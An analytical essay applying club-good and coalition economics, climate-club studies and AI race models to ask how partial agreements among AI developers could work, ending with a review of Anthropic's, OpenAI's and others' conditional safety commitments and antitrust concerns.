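The members of an agreement could publish an incident plan or share it only with the companies that helped pay for it. Economists call something a club good if many people can use it at once but its owners can deny it to non-payers. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples.

The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of clubs in 1965. When a swimming club admits another member, each member's share of the cost falls but the pool gets more crowded, so at some point the club is better off admitting no one else. An incident plan stays just as useful to its members when other companies use it too, so the only reason to withhold it is to make those companies pay. If they still don't pay, withholding the plan deprives them of something useful without benefiting the members.

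Few goods are entirely open or entirely closed. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) quotes Buchanan's remark that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". So it makes sense to ask how much of the benefit members would have to withhold from non-payers before everyone preferred to join.

### How much exclusion is enough?

Suppose outsiders in the six-actor example lose a share *e* of the benefit. If *k* actors pay, each payer still nets 4*k* − 10, but each outsider gets only 4*k*(1 − *e*).

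If all six pay, each nets 14. An actor that leaves while the other five carry on gets 20(1 − *e*). Nobody gains by leaving if

*20(1 − e) ≤ 14*,

which means that *e* must be at least 0.3. The other five no longer have to threaten to stop paying, which was a threat that the leaver had good reason to doubt.

Coalitions of four or five need more exclusion than a coalition of six:

| Members | Share *e* needed to keep them all in |
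|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.3 |

Leaving always saves an actor 6, but in a larger coalition the leaver loses a share of a larger benefit. If sixty actors were paying, withholding about 2.5% of the benefit from anyone who left would be enough to keep them all in.

Getting all six actors to pay is difficult. If *e* is 0.4 and three actors are paying, an outsider gets 7.2 by staying out and 6 by joining, so no outsider joins alone. But if two outsiders join together, each gets 10, and the last one then gains by joining too. An agreement that takes effect only when five have signed would solve this problem. Without such a condition, the coalition may stay at three, and exclusion then cuts the six actors' total gain from 42 to 27.6 without making the three members better off.

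### Members who don't pay

The cases so far assume that everyone who joins the agreement pays. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, actors can stay out, join and pay, or join and contribute nothing beyond a possible joining fee. Members keep a share *e* of the benefit, and the rest goes to everybody.

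In one version of the model, the actors can calculate what they would gain by changing their behaviour. With no joining fee, the condition for the sixth actor to join and pay becomes 2*e* + 0.4 > 1, so *e* must again exceed 0.3. But that actor would do better by joining without paying, because it would get the full 20 from the other five. The agreement therefore has to give access only to those who pay, not to everyone who joins.

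Vasconcelos and colleagues also find that if extra contributions bring diminishing returns, even the most successful coalitions tend to have some outsiders and some members who free-ride.

In another version, the actors know nothing about the payoffs and copy those who have done better on average. A single coalition then always collapses, however much its members can withhold from outsiders. All members get the same benefit whether or not they paid for it, so those who paid always look less successful. As more members copy the non-payers, the benefit disappears and actors no longer have a reason to belong.

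Cooperation survives better if the actors form many overlapping coalitions. Coalitions with more payers produce more, so actors can see that paying can be worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated 100 actors with an *e* of 0.5 and found that tighter limits on the size of each coalition led more actors to join and more members to pay.

This result depends on strong assumptions. All the coalitions are the same size and get the same benefit from the same contributions, and an actor that pays in one coalition pays in all of them. The model also has actors copy one another, which poorly describes a few companies or governments that can read a contract and work out what it is worth to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open what would happen if the excludable benefits ran out, or if the largest actor free-rode on every coalition.

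### Separate penalties for staying out

Members can also leave the good open to everyone and penalise non-payers in some unrelated way. Any penalty larger than the 6 an actor saves by not paying would be enough, and everyone could still get the full benefits of the safety work.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) applies this idea to climate change. Countries can't exclude non-payers from the benefits of a stable climate, but they can tax imports from them. Each club member would maintain a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff wouldn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

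In one of his examples, the carbon price is $25 a ton and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Much of this difference comes from the tariffs it could charge countries still outside, and that gain would disappear if everyone joined. But the club's tariffs would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stayed out, which alone is more than the $8.2 billion advantage of staying out.

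Nordhaus tested tariffs from 0% to 10% in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. The results with tariffs depended on how much the club asked of its members:

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Effect of tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at about 2% |
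| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't increase the tariff's cost to outsiders. At $100, most countries in the model would rather pay the tariff than join. The club then has few members, so outsiders face tariffs in only a few markets.

### Can a small club afford to use sanctions?

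Nordhaus assumes that countries would change trade law to forbid retaliation. In *Boon or Bane?*, Hagen and Schneider (2017) find that if outsiders can retaliate with tariffs of their own, sanctions make large coalitions more stable and small ones less stable. Small coalitions become less stable because each member faces tariffs from most of the world and can escape them by leaving.

The six-actor example shows the same pattern. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 1.2 on each outsider, each outsider imposes the same penalty on each member in return, and nobody gains from imposing penalties. An actor that left a coalition of six would face penalties totaling 6 and end up with 14, no more than it had as a member. But in a coalition of three, retaliation by the three outsiders would lower each member's payoff by 3.6, turning a gain of 2 into a loss of 1.6, so the members would do better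 without penalties.

Hagen and Schneider's *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of a study they later published, concludes that sanctions work only if the club includes both Europe and the United States. It adds that sanctions can substantially damage trade even if they enlarge the club.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) are more optimistic in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, although outsiders can retaliate in their model too. A few founding members commit first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. The club sets the highest carbon price at which every country joins, so none pays a penalty. The club achieves 33% of the emissions cut that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would bring if the EU is the only founder, and 68%, at a carbon price of $89 a tonne, if the United States and China are founders too.

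This only partly answers Hagen and Schneider, who find that small clubs fail because members leave. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour require the founders to end up better off than they are today, but don't let them leave. Their results therefore show what a committed group of founders could achieve, but it is less clear that a small group would stay committed while waiting for others to join.

Another option is to ask less of the countries that join later. In the model of Iverson (2024), these countries must set a carbon price equal to a fixed fraction of the founders' average price, or face tariffs. This matching agreement gives the founders a reason to raise their own price, since the others then have to raise theirs. In the model, the stable group of founders is the United States and the EU, and the arrangement achieves about a third of the ideal reduction in emissions.

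These figures all come from models, and in Casari and Tavoni's laboratory test such a club didn't raise the players' total surplus.

### What can a safety agreement withhold?

Members of an agreement on AI safety can restrict some of what they produce, but the most important benefit may be one that they can't restrict:

| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | Would withholding it endanger the members? |
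|---|---|---|
| Testing tools | Yes | Yes, if outsiders have nothing as good |
| Results of safety tests | Yes | Yes, if outsiders' systems have the same faults |
| Reports of incidents | Yes | Yes, because outsiders may repeat the mistakes |
| Certification | Yes | Probably not |
| Access to markets | Yes, if members include governments or large customers | Probably not |
| Lower chance of a shared catastrophe | No | – |

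To reach an *e* of 0.3, the members in the six-actor example must be able to withhold 1.2 of the 4 that each payment is worth to an outsider. Suppose 3 of the 4 comes from a lower chance of catastrophe and 1 from tools and data. Even if the members withheld all the tools and data, *e* would be only 0.25, and an actor would still gain by leaving.

They would then need a separate penalty, such as restricted market access. If large customers bought only from certified companies, a company could lose far more than 6 by refusing to pay. Certification would have to require doing the safety work, because certifying every member would also reward those who did nothing.

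Restricting market access has limits similar to those of Nordhaus's tariff. The threat of losing customers might persuade a company to pay for better testing but not to delay its most profitable model, because the delay would cost more while the penalty stayed the same. A few small buyers would also have little influence. Companies that jointly shut a rival out of a market may break competition law, so governments are better placed to set conditions on market access.

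Unger (2026) warns that a small club that sets standards for the whole world raises serious questions of fairness and could reinforce inequalities between richer and poorer countries. A safety certificate could likewise reinforce inequalities between companies if a few leading ones designed the tests and smaller competitors couldn't afford to take them.

### Withholding safety knowledge

In the six-actor example, how much outsiders lost did not affect the members. With safety knowledge it does, because an accident at an outside company can harm the members too.

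Suppose the five companies in an agreement have a testing tool that would cut the chance of a major accident at a sixth company, F, from 5% to 1%. An accident would cost each member 100. If the members withhold the tool and F stays out, each bears an expected loss 4 higher than if they had given F the tool for free. If F joins to get the tool, its payment is worth 4 to each member. Withholding the tool therefore makes sense only if it is more than 50% likely to persuade F to join.

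If each member would lose 1,000 in an accident, that figure rises to about 91%. So the case for using safety knowledge as a bargaining chip is weaker for more severe possible disasters.

F may also doubt the threat to withhold the tool, because once it has refused to join, the members can make themselves safer by giving it the tool anyway. Denying F access to customers doesn't have this drawback, since losing sales doesn't make F's systems more accident-prone and may reduce their use.

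Rival governments have shared safety knowledge to protect themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War (Ding, 2024, *Keep your enemies safer*). This included work on permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on this precedent to suggest that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own protection.

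But some AI safety research also helps developers build more powerful systems, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion any bigger. Suppose a method halves the chance of an accident with any model, but also lets F build a new model that would otherwise be three times as dangerous as its old one. F's risk then rises from 5% to 7.5%. Sharing the method reduces the risk only if the new model would otherwise be less than twice as dangerous as the old one.

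Some safety measures also work only with advanced AI, as Blomquist and colleagues note. Sharing such a measure might not help a less advanced developer unless the members also shared the technology needed to use it, which could be what they wanted to withhold.

RAND concludes that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and focus on matters such as incident reporting and risk management procedures. Withholding incident reports is a poor way to get outsiders to pay, because they could then repeat dangerous mistakes, and sharing the reports usually does little to help anyone build a stronger model. Members could share urgent warnings with everyone and exchange other incident reports with outsiders that provide their own. An outsider that refused to pay might still agree to this, and its reports would help make the members safer.

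## Can outsiders undo what a partial coalition achieves?

Outsiders can also cancel out part of what the members pay for. The six-actor example has so far assumed that outsiders behave the same way whatever the coalition does. In practice, they may respond by contributing less, doing more of the harmful activity, or following the members' example.

### Contributing less or doing more harm

As in the earlier example of two labs, outsiders may do less research if a coalition funds more. Economists call this crowding out, and it happens when each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before. Let *b* be how quickly the value of another unit falls as the total rises, and *c* how quickly an outsider's cost per unit rises as it does more. If *n* identical outsiders are all contributing, they take back a share

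*nb/(nb + c)*

of whatever the coalition adds. If *b* and *c* are equal, one outsider takes back half and three take back three quarters. In the FAO study's treaty example, *b* was zero, so each outsider cut its pollution by 40 regardless of what the members did.

Outsiders do more harm when the members' restraint makes the harmful activity more profitable for them. If some whaling crews hold back, the others find more whales. If a company delays a risky AI model, its customers may go to a competitor, which can spend the extra income on a riskier model. This can only happen if outsiders have the capacity to take on the extra business.

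Leakage is the share of a coalition's gain that outsiders undo in either way. If it is *ℓ*, each member of a coalition of *k* in the six-actor example nets

*4k(1 − ℓ) − 10*,

so members gain only if *ℓ* is below 1 − 2.5/*k*.

| Members | Members gain if leakage is below | Each member nets at 30% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | −1.6 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 4 |

At 30% leakage, the stable coalition has four members instead of three, because three would lose money, which makes each of the four pivotal. But each member gains only 1.2, compared with 2 in the three-member coalition without leakage.

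Leakage can also exceed 100%. Suppose a competitor causes three times as much harm per customer as the members do. If more than a third of the customers the members turn away go to that competitor, the members' restraint increases total harm.

### When do outsiders follow?

Outsiders follow if the coalition makes acting more worthwhile for them. The airlines and computer owners in the earlier tipping examples followed because their neighbours had become less dangerous. A coalition can also encourage outsiders to act by making a safer technology cheaper or a shared target achievable.

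Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni tested this in *Luring others into climate action*, using a game in which a partial coalition couldn't avert the danger alone. The players were 434 students. In each round, groups of seven divided 50 units each between two projects. A unit in the harmful project earned its investor 10 but cost every group member 1. A unit in the clean project earned 6 and cost nobody anything. If a group put more than 105 units into the harmful project, there was a 50% chance that all its members would lose their earnings for that round. Players would earn 255 each if they all put 15 units into the harmful project, and an average of 75 if they all put in 50.

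In most versions, players could join a coalition before investing. For example, the rules allowed each member of a two-player coalition at most 5 harmful units, and each member of a four-player coalition at most 9. Outsiders could invest as they liked, so only a coalition of all seven could guarantee that the group stayed within the cap. In some versions, the clean project also became more profitable with each additional member, either for members only or for everyone.

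| Version | Average number of members | Average harmful units per outsider | Groups that exceeded the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 27.3 | 89% |
| Coalition only | 1.7 | 29.2 | 83% |
| Small extra gain for members | 2.5 | 30.1 | 81% |
| Small extra gain for everyone | 1.8 | 24.0 | 68% |
| Large extra gain for members | 4.3 | 26.6 | 56% |
| Large extra gain for everyone | 2.5 | 26.4 | 59% |

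A coalition with no extra gain reduced harmful investment, but it didn't significantly reduce how often groups exceeded the cap. The averages suggest that outsiders undid about 30% of the members' reduction. The true figure could be zero, because the most cooperative players may have joined the coalition, which would raise average harmful investment among outsiders even if nobody changed their behaviour.

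When the gains were small, sharing them with everyone worked better than keeping them for members. Fewer players joined the coalition, but outsiders invested less in the harmful project. When the gains were large, keeping them for members attracted a bigger coalition, but sharing them worked about as well with a smaller one. So the case for withholding benefits from non-payers is weak unless the benefits are large enough to bring in many members. Even in the best version, more than half the groups exceeded the cap.

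### Races in which caution costs speed

If AI developers are racing each other, a careful one gives its rivals a better chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a given capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

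If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of

*Δ/e*,

where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. The second team could overtake by choosing a level just below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to it, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it.

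The model has no coalitions, but its formula suggests what one could achieve. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and A leads B by 0.05, D by 0.3, and everyone else by more. A then chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If a binding agreement stops B from overtaking A, D becomes A's closest rival, and A can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. An agreement between A and D that left out B would achieve nothing, because B would still be A's closest rival.

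More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does knowing who is ahead. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

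### Safety improvements that backfire

A coalition that publishes safety research may encourage outsiders to take bigger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology in stages until one of them can use it safely. Before then, each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*.

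In one example, one state starts ahead and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, they use the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version.

Solving the model with the same values shows that a safety improvement can backfire. If research cuts the risk of each full deployment from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to 17%, even if the states settle on the safest stable behaviour. Cutting the risk to 6% would still leave the overall chance of disaster at about 6%, higher than the original 4%.

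Outsiders undo safety gains mainly when hostility between rivals is mild. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most powerful systems, so making those systems safer reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until the results can reduce the risk substantially.

They also find that a clear lead can be more dangerous than a close race. When enmity is high, a laggard whose technology gives it some chance of winning may cut corners because it has little hope otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. A laggard with almost no chance of winning doesn't try. This danger doesn't appear in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, where a larger lead always makes the leader more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind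 led to less safe development in its experiment.

The leader may be able to persuade the laggard to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries in return, as in the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But if winning is worth a lot, it works only when the gap between the two is within a certain range.

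### Voluntary promises with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, examine a race in which careless teams work *s* times as fast as careful ones. A careless team that wins has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its own gains. When the prize is large, the outcome depends on *p*:

- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, teams are careless, and they earn more on average than if they were all careful.
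- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams would earn more if they were all careful, but they tend to be careless.
- If *p* is higher still, teams tend to be careful without any agreement.

If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the middle range runs from 33% to 78%. At 50%, two careless teams earn three quarters as much per unit of time as two careful ones. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so it earns 1.5 times as much as it would if both were careful.

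Punishing all carelessness can make teams too cautious when the risk (*p*) is low. Han and colleagues instead let pairs of teams promise to be careful and punish only those that break the promise, not those that refuse to make it. In their simulations, teams stayed careful more often when the risk was in the middle range, without becoming overcautious when it was low. Many of the teams willing to promise were careful only if their rival had promised too, so a rival couldn't get ahead of them by refusing.

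The result is less encouraging for dangers that everyone shares. In this model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, so leaving low-risk carelessness unpunished does no harm to others. If a disaster at one lab could harm everybody, teams that became careless in response to a refusal would add to the danger. The model also covers only promises between two teams.

### Would two rivals pause?

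*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere, examines when two states would pause the development of superintelligence. In the model, a state that pauses proceeds more slowly but with no risk of catastrophe, and it may still develop superintelligence first. If a state that races wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale.

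The model has four regimes. In its most hostile version, where a state gains nothing if its rival wins, the formulas give the following boundaries:

| Regime | What the states do | Evenly matched | One state ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | – |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | – | *C* below 3.9 |
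| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.9 |

A conditional agreement is most useful in the Trust regime, where each state would pause if it were sure the other would too. In the Preemption regime, each would break such an agreement unless it faced a penalty. If losing to a rival were less harmful, both regime boundaries for evenly matched states would fall, making a pause easier to agree on.

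The same formulas show how much one state can achieve by pausing alone. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race. If the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't, it falls to:

| Leader's lead | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 3% |

Pausing sets a state back 0.15 on the same scale. A state ahead by 0.3 still wins about 82% of the time if it pauses, but a state level with its rival usually loses.

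A column in The New Indian Express uses this model to criticise plans to slow American AI while restricting China's supply of chips. It argues that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That is true of the laggard's incentives in the model, but a laggard with fewer chips is also less likely to win, so restricting its supply can still reduce the risk.

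Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a pause more plausible. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show concern, but not whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be, say, nine times as bad as winning would be good.

### How long can a coalition hold back?

Whether restraint by some developers lowers the total risk depends on how far ahead they are, how fast outsiders would advance without them, and whether a careless outsider could cause the harm alone.

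Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are only a few months apart and American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company that paused alone could therefore lose its place within months, while a coalition of all the leading American companies would have more time before Chinese companies caught up.

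Outsiders may also slow down when the leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, for example, and copy methods already proven efficient. If American companies held back new models for longer, their competitors would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

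Suppose the members have a seven-month lead and stop completely. If outsiders continue at full speed, they catch up in seven months. If having no new work to copy halves their speed, they take 14 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, much longer than either delay. He therefore favours an international agreement.

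Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that members could limit their losses by resuming work if nobody else pauses. The pause would also test whether outsiders follow, although a short one might end before they had time to respond. Irving doubts that a conditional promise is always easier to obtain than a pause by one company, because a company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do.

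A long lead helps most if the race ends once somebody has built the technology safely. Roussel and colleagues assume the race does end then, but accept that the losing state might still build its own. Suppose two developers will each eventually build a system with an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one takes the time to make its system safe, the total risk falls from about 28% to 15%. Reducing it further would require the other developer to adopt the same precautions or give up its system. The first developer's caution alone would achieve nothing against an attacker who needs only one unguarded model.

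## What have AI developers promised to do if others do the same?

A developer that doubts the value of being careful alone can promise to be careful if its rivals are. Some AI companies have published statements like this. None is a contract between rivals, and each company usually decides for itself whether the others have done enough.

### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company dropped this commitment because, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could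 no longer do useful safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic won't commit to those industry-wide measures on its own.

Instead, an appendix makes three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
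| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

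A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that AI couldn't yet build its own successor but might soon. The first two promises may therefore not have applied yet.

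The first promise doesn't require competitors to do anything, but it no longer binds Anthropic if one of them catches up. This fits the race models in which a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger.

The second comes closest to a conditional commitment, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful enough. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five are is 59%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each of them.

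If OpenAI and Google adopted the second promise word for word, each of the three companies would wait for evidence that the other two had already contained the risk. Their promises would be circular, like those of A, B and C, but Heitzig's rule couldn't resolve them, because Anthropic's promise depends on what competitors have already achieved, not on what they have promised. One company would therefore have to act before the others, and Anthropic says it intends to invest in visible demonstrations of its own safety, which could help.

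The three promises leave out the important case where Anthropic has close competitors and one of them is careless. The third promise might still apply, but it doesn't require a delay. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

### When a rival's carelessness loosens the rules

By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

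Anthropic's second promise is to be more cautious if every competitor is careful, while OpenAI's clause lets it be less cautious if any competitor is careless. The two rules could lead to much the same behaviour if everyone could see how careful each company was, because one careless competitor would both release Anthropic from its promise and let OpenAI invoke its clause. If five competitors each had an independent 10% chance of being careless, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them was.

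The two rules differ most when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has confirmed that a competitor lacks them, while Anthropic's second promise takes effect only once Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are safe.

Anthropic's policy used to work more like OpenAI's. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. Because the policy already had this condition, the February change mainly reversed the burden of proof. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but says that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep.

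### What Anthropic did alone and what it wants from others

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never join. The same objection applies to any condition that requires everyone to take part. An expectation is also weaker than a promise, though it might still encourage a rival that wants to pause but fears doing so alone.

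A month later, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories didn't promise to do anything. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a plan seemed better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

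Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September with a plan in three steps. Anthropic would take the first step alone, the second needed other companies and the third needed other governments. In November he added two more steps that Anthropic would take alone, and a proposal for legislation:

| Measure | Who has to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same access as employees | Each company | Under way at Anthropic, and OpenAI has said it will follow |
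| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic | In progress until January or later |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic | On trial |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before doing so | Every frontier company, by law | Proposed |
| Agree on common standards and limits on pace | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Proposed |
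| Coordinate with China | Governments | The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline |

Anthropic's voluntary wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). The EU's climate offer also paired a smaller unconditional step with a larger conditional one. Amodei, however, wants a law to impose the longer wait on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He hasn't offered to accept it on the condition that the other two do.

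Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded quickly to the first step, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The November delay has had less obvious influence so far. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours, but instead proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

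Coordination between governments will be harder. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be more difficult, followed by a speed limit on self-improving AI and then a full pause. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

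Two weeks later, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia nevertheless signed a one-page accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The six companies form a partial coalition, but the accord has no activation condition, so none of them can use it to make the others' precautions depend on its own.

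### Safety agreement or cartel?

Companies that agree to delay their products are restricting output, like the three firms in Heitzig's example that gained at their customers' expense. Such agreements are suspect under American competition law, even when the parties cite safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding by engineers because such bidding endangered the public.

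A conditional offer can be legally risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had used an earnings call to set out the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. An AI developer's offer to delay its next model if OpenAI delays its own would have a similar form.

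*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on pace. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. The two positions are compatible because a company can test and monitor its own models without consulting anyone, and needs legal protection only for measures that depend on its rivals.

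Critics doubt that the companies should get such protection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

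The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. This criticism, usually called regulatory capture, fits some of the measures better than others. Audits cost a small company a larger share of its income, although Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier. A waiting period for models that greatly advance AI would mostly slow the leaders and help others catch up. But a general limit on the pace of development could keep companies in their current positions, with Anthropic in the lead.

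Showing that the companies would benefit isn't enough. A, B and C also signed their agreement because each gained from it, but that agreement differs from a cartel because D, E and F gained too.

### A pledge by individual researchers

Employees could also make conditional promises without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes that researchers pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier developer sign. They could take leave, walk out or insist on doing only safety work. The proposal does not specify either number, and it lists seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

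A secure website would verify where the signatories worked and keep their names secret until the condition was satisfied. Until then, it would publish the number of pledges at each company, with labels such as "Org. A" in place of the companies' names. Signing would therefore carry little risk at first, as with an assurance contract. But a researcher couldn't be sure which company was delaying the agreement, so they couldn't tell whether one more signature from their own company was likely to matter.

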